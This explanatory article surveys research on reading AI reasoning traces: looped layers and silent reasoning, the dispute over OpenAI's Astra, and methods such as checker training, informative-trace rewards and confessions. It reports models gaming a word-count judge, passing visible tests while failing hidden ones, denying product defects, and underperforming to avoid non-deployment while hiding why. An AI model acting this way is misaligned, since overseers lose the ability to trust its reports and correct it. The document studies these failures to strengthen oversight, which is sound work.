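A model with more layers can also carry out more steps in a row for each token, so it has less need to extend the chain of steps by writing text. A looped transformer gets the extra depth by running some or all of its layers more than once. Raschka, a specialist in language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 with 22 layers. It passes each token's activations through all 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, with the same weights, for a total of 44 steps.

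| Design | Steps of depth per token | Blocks of weights to store | Blocks of computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 blocks, run once | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 22 blocks, run twice | 44 | 22 | 44 |
| 44 blocks, run once | 44 | 44 | 44 |

Looping halves the number of weights compared with 44 separate blocks, but it saves almost no computation. It also doesn't reduce the number of activations the model has to store for later tokens, because each of the two passes produces a different set.

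The toy model that can do two operations per token had to write 37, then 120, then 30 to solve ((7 × 6 − 5) × 3 + 9) ÷ 4. If it runs its layers twice, it can do four operations before writing anything, so it writes only 120 and 30. The 37 still exists in the activations, but it no longer appears in the trace.

Other designs loop more. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 steps. A 2025 research model has two opening blocks, four that repeat and two closing ones, and whoever runs it chooses the number of repeats. With 32 repeats, its depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Raschka reports that this model's scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight repeats, while its scores in grade-school maths and programming kept improving. In another study, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths. Both results fit the argument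 that sequential steps matter for some tasks and not for others.

All these models can still write a reasoning trace. Looping a fixed number of times raises the limit on silent steps but doesn't remove it. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, could remove it by mixing the last layer's activations for one token into the input for the next. A result near the top of the network can then return to the bottom without the model writing it down, and the chain of unwritten steps can grow with every token. This is a form of latent reasoning, in which a model carries its working forward as activations instead of words. A billion-parameter model with this design wrote shorter traces on maths problems with no loss of accuracy, but its traces were no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions. The experiment doesn't establish whether the shorter traces were less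 faithful.

### What looping saves

Developers loop layers to get a better model for the same money, but estimates of the saving vary widely. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, argues that most earlier comparisons were unfair because they held only the number of weights fixed. A 12-layer model that loops to 24 layers stores half as many weights as a 24-layer model but needs roughly as much computation. If the looped model beats an ordinary 12-layer model, the extra computation may be the reason.

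The researchers therefore matched three things: computation per token, total weights and the memory needed for earlier tokens. In one pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers, each 1,280 numbers wide. The looped one ran its middle six layers twice, for 18 in all. Since computation grows roughly with

layers run × width²

they narrowed the looped model to 1,056, which makes the two totals 19.7 million and 20.1 million. Narrower layers hold fewer weights. To make up for this, they gave each layer 288 experts instead of 192. (Experts are small subnetworks, of which each token uses only a few.)

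*SMELT* repeated the comparison for models with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. According to curves fitted to the results, the looped models needed 6.8 to 18.0% less training compute to predict text equally well. Earlier work on models without experts had suggested a smaller benefit. In that work, running a block twice helped only as much as having 2^0.46, or about 1.4, separate blocks, so looped models performed worse with equal compute. *SMELT* suggests that they may have performed worse because they had fewer weights.

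Press reports gave much larger figures. In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, Kahn (2026) reported that studies had found the same performance with 50 to 90% less computing power. Kahn doesn't name the studies, and the figure may come from comparisons of stored weights, where savings of that size are common. Some designs do skip computation for easy tokens, but the matched comparison is better evidence of how much computation looping itself saves.

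### The dispute over Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used looping, and critics responded before OpenAI had published anything about its design. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the step "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading the agents' traces had been one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

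Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that if OpenAI made looping normal, other companies might copy it and go much further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made this point to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

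Pachocki had replied to the report by warning of "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki agreed that the value of traces for monitoring was fragile and declining, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. TNW notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models and to consider this when deciding whether to release them. Other co-authors worked at Redwood Research, which employs Ryan Greenblatt, one of Astra's main critics.

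OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which would amount to an admission. Raschka found no official confirmation but thinks looping is highly likely. Pachocki's statement about depth fits both a model that runs its layers twice and one with twice as many ordinary layers. The claim that OpenAI knowingly made the reasoning less visible to improve the model's abilities also rests only on reports.

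The statement about depth is partly reassuring, because a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can't contain a long hidden chain of loops between one token and the next. But it can still leave out intermediate results that a shallower model would have to write, as the toy model does. On the trend Ward and colleagues found, the horizon for silent reasoning, measured in human time, grew about eightfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.5. If depth at most doubled, either training accounts for much of that rise or doubling depth far more than doubles the horizon. The first possibility would support Pachocki's view of the causes, but it would also make the trend harder to stop.

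Greenblatt's concern did not depend on how OpenAI had built Astra. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve "hard competition math problems entirely in its head". In the later test, Astra answered 77% of such problems with no written steps, which largely supports this.

Raschka sees less cause for alarm. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need fewer tokens, much as a well-prepared student uses less scratch paper in an exam. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone is strongly concerned that Sol is so much less interpretable. This is a fair reason not to treat a short trace as a sign of concealment, since the reader loses nothing when a trace has no wrong turns because the model took none.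 But solving a problem without writing down any steps is different from making fewer mistakes, because the model still does the intermediate work and nobody sees it. Sol may in fact be harder to follow than Luna, since an earlier OpenAI experiment found a similar difference between larger and smaller models.

### Better behaved and harder to follow

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably stays within the limits people set for it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but OpenAI found its traces less informative about misbehaviour. Raschka, who read the full safety report, says that it mostly links this decline to shorter traces that contain less information.

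The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave well and still be hard to monitor. But the second finding weakens the evidence for the first. If the system that raised the flags relies partly on traces, a model with less informative traces could get fewer flags without behaving any better. Checking the model's actions directly avoids this problem.

### What increases silent reasoning

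Pachocki had promised to explain the causes of the decline, and OpenAI published a study of them in November 2026. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked at two abilities that could make traces less useful: silent reasoning and controllability, which is how far a model can control what it writes in its trace.

They found that silent reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any training as an assistant:

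perplexity = exp( − average of ln *p* )

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. One likely reason for the link is that much human writing states a result without the working. To predict the total at the bottom of an invoice, a model has to add up the items itself.

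Some changes in architecture also improved silent reasoning, so critics were right that design matters. Controllability rose instead because of reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could work silently may still write everything down. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

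If lower perplexity is a main cause, a promise not to loop layers would not be enough, because the first stage of training basically aims to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of the original models and the silent reasoning of the finished ones, and asks all leading developers to publish both figures. The correlation can't isolate the effect of perplexity, because size, data and other factors also improve from one model to the next. Perplexity may still be a useful warning, because a developer knows it before the final model is finished.

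Outside testers have seen a similar decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models. Many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Paying for a longer trace

Developers can get some readability back by using a smaller model and letting it write more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with a family of models whose initial training compute varied about a hundredfold. The researchers gave every model the same further training in maths, science and coding. They then ran each one at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how much it wrote, and compared models that performed equally well.

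To score monitorability, they had another model read the traces and actions and judge, for example, whether a hint had influenced the answer. As *monitoring monitorability* explains, the score is

score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

An observer who detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. An observer who flags every answer scores zero, because they clear none of the uninfluenced ones.

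A small model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a large one that reasoned briefly, and an observer could learn more from its trace. As the argument about depth predicts, a large model does more calculation per token and can keep more of its work in the activations, while a small model has to write more of its work down.

A smaller model that reasons for longer to match a larger one uses more computation, which grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 20,000 tokens to do equally well. The small model then uses twice as much computation, even though each of its tokens takes a tenth as much. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the slightly better answers a developer could have had by spending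 the same extra computation on letting the large model reason for longer. The comparison doesn't include waiting time, which could matter a lot to a user watching an agent work.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized ones did not fit the pattern, so chance may have affected the results. The tasks used to match performance were similar to those in training, and a small model may fall further behind on unfamiliar ones. A smaller model may also be unable to solve the hardest problems, however much it writes. Using a smaller model that writes more seems more practical for tasks such as booking a flight, where a model well below the frontier is good enough.

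Another option, which uses less computation, is to generate more text only when somebody has a question. In the same study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their earlier answers, such as whether a hint had meaningfully affected their choice, and kept the original trace in the conversation. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly the first time. It helped less when the observer saw the new answer without the new trace, because the traces contained more information than the answers. A developer investigating the travel program could read both, but the traveller would normally see the answer and, at most, a summary of the trace.

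## Training models to give truer reasons

Asking a model for more text helps only if the text is accurate. Developers could try to train models to give truer reasons the way they train them to give correct answers. The model writes several responses, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the best ones more likely. Scoring reasons is difficult because, as *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) points out, the reasoning an explanation should match is usually unknown. The judge can assess only whether the explanation looks good, so training makes explanations more plausible but not necessarily truer. If the judge finds the Denver connection a more convincing reason than the order of the list, the travel program will learn to give the Denver connection as its reason, regardless of what caused the booking.

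This kind of reward can fail badly even in maths, where answers are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for how convincing a judge model found its solutions. With enough training, the share of correct solutions fell below 20%, although some judges became hard to fool after several rounds of retraining.

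Rewarding only correct answers avoids this problem, but when Anthropic tried it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, faithfulness improved at first and soon levelled off. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when rewards based on checkable results teach a model to make claims it can't support, and offers a way to predict this before training. Its experiments used small models on code, grade-school maths and a synthetic task, so the prediction may not hold for agents doing open-ended work.

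### Letting a program produce the answer

Lyu and colleagues avoid the scoring problem by making the written steps produce the answer. A language model translates the question into a short program, with comments that break the question into parts. Ordinary software, such as a Python interpreter or a planner, then runs the program and outputs the answer.

For example, when asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the density of each and a rule for comparing them. The software then applies the rule and concludes that the pear would not sink. With OpenAI's Codex, this method beat ordinary reasoning traces on nine of ten sets of questions. The relative gain in accuracy ranged from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on working out family relationships from short stories. The gain may now be smaller, because today's models make fewer mistakes in ordinary reasoning traces. But however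 good the model is, the answer is still guaranteed to come from the software running what the model wrote.

The guarantee doesn't cover what goes into the program. The densities come from the model's memory, and the software ignores the comments, so a comment could misdescribe the code below it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which does the same with logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has translated the problem correctly. *SymbolLKG* (2026) sends error messages back to the model until the program runs or time runs out, and describes the result as a rigorous proof or a logically valid solution. But a program that misstates the question may still run without errors and prove the answer to a different question.

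Lyu and colleagues don't claim to explain why the model wrote a particular program. Suppose the travel program writes "drop connections under 60 minutes, then take the cheapest flight left", which selects the $260 nonstop flight. The rule determines the booking, but the model may have already settled on the nonstop flight without saying so, then chosen 60 minutes because that limit excludes the Denver flight. With a 45-minute limit, the program would have chosen the Denver flight.

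The method also restricts what a model can do. *FLARE* (2024) points out that the model has to write valid code every time and can't use fuzzy reasoning. This is acceptable for comparing fares, but not for judging whether a hotel's reviews sound sincere.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted solutions whose errors a reader could spot, which is a stricter standard than being easy to read. They trained a large model on grade-school maths together with a much smaller one that checked its work:

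1. Train the checker to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. Tell the large model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and reward it for solutions that are convincing and correct in the first role, or convincing and wrong in the second.
3. Add its new solutions to the checker's training data and start another round.

The reward depends on how far the checker's score for a solution is above or below the average for that problem.

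| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Below average, correct or wrong | −1 | −1 |

The checker learns from the sneaky solutions what a convincing mistake looks like, so the helpful model can't get a high score through style alone.

The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the large model only to get the right answer made it very accurate, but it solved each problem in several ways and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. When the model was trained with the checker instead, they could judge its helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model. The helpful model was more accurate than the original but less accurate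 than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

They think they may have overestimated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both working and explanation. One model could instead solve the problem in its own way, and a second could rewrite the solution for readers. This might reduce accuracy little or not at all, but readers would get an explanation written after the fact.

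The method worked well when the checker was trained with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak models whose solutions were hard to check. A checker as large as the model it checked did not become harder to fool, and the model's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study with some design flaws, contractors got worse at spotting these as training went on.

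Checkable solutions make an answer easier to verify, as Fok and Weld recommend, but they may not be faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets a reader judge whether a solution is correct without considering how the model reasoned. Their method also needs known answers for training, and many of an agent's choices, such as which hotel to book, have no single right answer.

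### Traces that carry information about the output

Developers could instead train the reasoning trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* notes that penalising undesirable content in traces can remove the text without removing the behaviour. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward traces for being informative about what the model goes on to do, without specifying their content.

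They want to increase mutual information, which here means how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. Suppose the travel program books the nonstop flight half the time and the Denver flight half the time. If its trace always reads "Let me compare the flights", a reader learns nothing about which it will book, and the mutual information is zero. If one trace always leads to the nonstop flight and another always leads to Denver, a reader can tell from the trace which of the two equally likely flights the program will book, which is one bit of information.

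To estimate this during training, the researchers have the model answer the same prompt several times. They then calculate how probable each output would have been after each of the traces:

reward = [ ln *P*(output after its own trace) − ln( average *P*(output after each trace) ) ] / length of output

Suppose the model writes four traces, two that favour the nonstop flight and two that favour Denver. The probability of booking the nonstop flight is 0.9 after each of the first two and 0.1 after each of the other two, so the average is 0.5. If the booking is a single token, a trace that favours the nonstop flight and leads to that booking gets a reward of ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If all four traces leave the probability at 0.5, the reward is zero.

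Training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also limits how much the probability of an output after a given trace can differ from that in the original model. This discourages the model from inventing a private code, such as using "Denver" to mean the nonstop flight. On graduate-level science questions, one model got 46.6% right when trained with this limit. Without it, the model got 27.4% right and its traces were almost four times as long.

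Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on models whose earlier training had made their traces less informative. One model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, while its traces described a general solution. Another, used for customer support, denied that products had defects. The last column comes from a separate AI model that tried to detect this behaviour from the traces.

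| Model | Stage | Responses with the behaviour | Cases detected from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Before | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Coding | After | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | Before | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer support | After | 24.5% | 93.1% |

The share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The coding model's traces also became more faithful, describing more often what its program did. Still, the observer missed more than 60% of the remaining cases. Longer traces don't explain the gain in detection, because rewarding length alone raised it only to 3.9%.

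Length mattered more in a third test, where the researchers had trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. A judge scored the traces out of 4 for completeness and readability. On science questions, the shortening had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but a reward for longer traces did comparably well.

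The method reduced accuracy little or not at all. For the original GPT-OSS-120B, the share of correct answers went from 50.4% to 49.6% on science questions and from 77.9% to 80.8% on competition maths. The main drawback was longer traces, which grew by about 60% on the science questions. The share of these science traces with at least one step that clearly changed the odds of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

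An informative trace may not be a faithful one. On three sets of harmful requests, the training made it easier for an observer to predict from part of a trace whether a small model's response would be safe. But the traces influenced the responses no more than they had before. An earlier paper partly by the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information between a trace and the output is necessary but not sufficient for an observer to learn about the output from the trace. The statement "I will book the nonstop flight" is highly informative about the output but gives no reason for it. When Anwar and colleagues removed such announcements from the traces, observers did almost as well, so the models had not simply learned to copy their answers into the trace.

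The method is weaker at revealing causes in the prompt, because all the traces it compares come from the same page, with the flights in the same order. If the program books the nonstop flight every time because it is listed first, the trace has no uncertainty about the choice to reduce, so mentioning the order earns no reward.

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) uses a related reward for models that locate objects in images. It keeps the model's trace, replaces its answer with the correct one, and measures how probable the correct answer is given the trace. This discourages traces that describe the wrong object, but it requires knowing the correct answers.

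### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

In late 2025, OpenAI introduced "confessions", a method that trains a model to write a report after it answers and leaves its reasoning trace alone. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

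The judge can still be wrong. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should win anyway, because a true admission is easy to write and easy to verify. Honesty earns more whenever

P(judge accepts an honest report) > P(judge accepts a false one)

If the judge believes honest reports 90% of the time and false ones half the time, the model should learn to report honestly.

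OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the letters. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. Even a weak judge can confirm a failure once the confession identifies which sentence has the wrong length.

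OpenAI used a newer version of the training to test confessions about several kinds of bad behaviour that the training had not targeted. The trained model was more likely to say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. This may be partly because it had learned to write more thorough reports, which is useful but different from becoming more honest.

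The results were worse on one test, in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the reports counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but omitted the reason, which was to stay below the limit.

The argument about honesty is harder to make for reasons, because the judge can count the words in a sentence but can't check whether the order of the list affected a booking. If it accepts the Denver explanation 90% of the time and "it was first on the list" 40% of the time, training again rewards the plausible reason more. In OpenAI's own tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, observers who read confessions often did worse than those who read traces, which suggests that this weakness is real.

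Confessions also work when a model writes no trace, so they could remain useful as models get better at reasoning silently. The judge doesn't need known answers, so developers can add confessions to almost any training task. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer people's questions honestly and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

Training a model to report its reasons more truthfully could also change how it does its main task, because both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small set of extra weights to produce the honest reports and switching them off while the model does its main task. The model's behavior on that task is therefore unchanged, but the honesty of the reports still depends on how the extra weights were trained.

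### What each approach can guarantee

Only the program-based method comes with a guarantee about how the model reached its answer. The other methods make good explanations more likely, and they serve different purposes.

| Approach | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program run by ordinary software | Certainty that the written rules produced the answer | Why the model wrote those rules |
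| Solutions a weaker model can check | A better chance of spotting a wrong answer | Whether the model reasoned that way |
| Informative traces | Better predictions of what the model will do | Which parts of the prompt led to the trace |
| Confessions | More admissions of failures that a judge can confirm | Causes that the judge can't check |

If the order of the list decided which flight the travel program booked, the program could satisfy all four without mentioning the order. It could write a rule that selects the top flight, explain the choice in steps that are easy to check, produce a trace that predicts the booking, and truthfully report that it followed every instruction.

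A developer who wants to reward the right reason first has to find it by experiment, as Li and colleagues did with planted hints. For the travel program, the developer could shuffle the flights on thousands of pages and reward the program for correctly reporting whether the order had changed the booking. This would take many extra runs and would directly teach the program to report only the influences the developer had thought to test.
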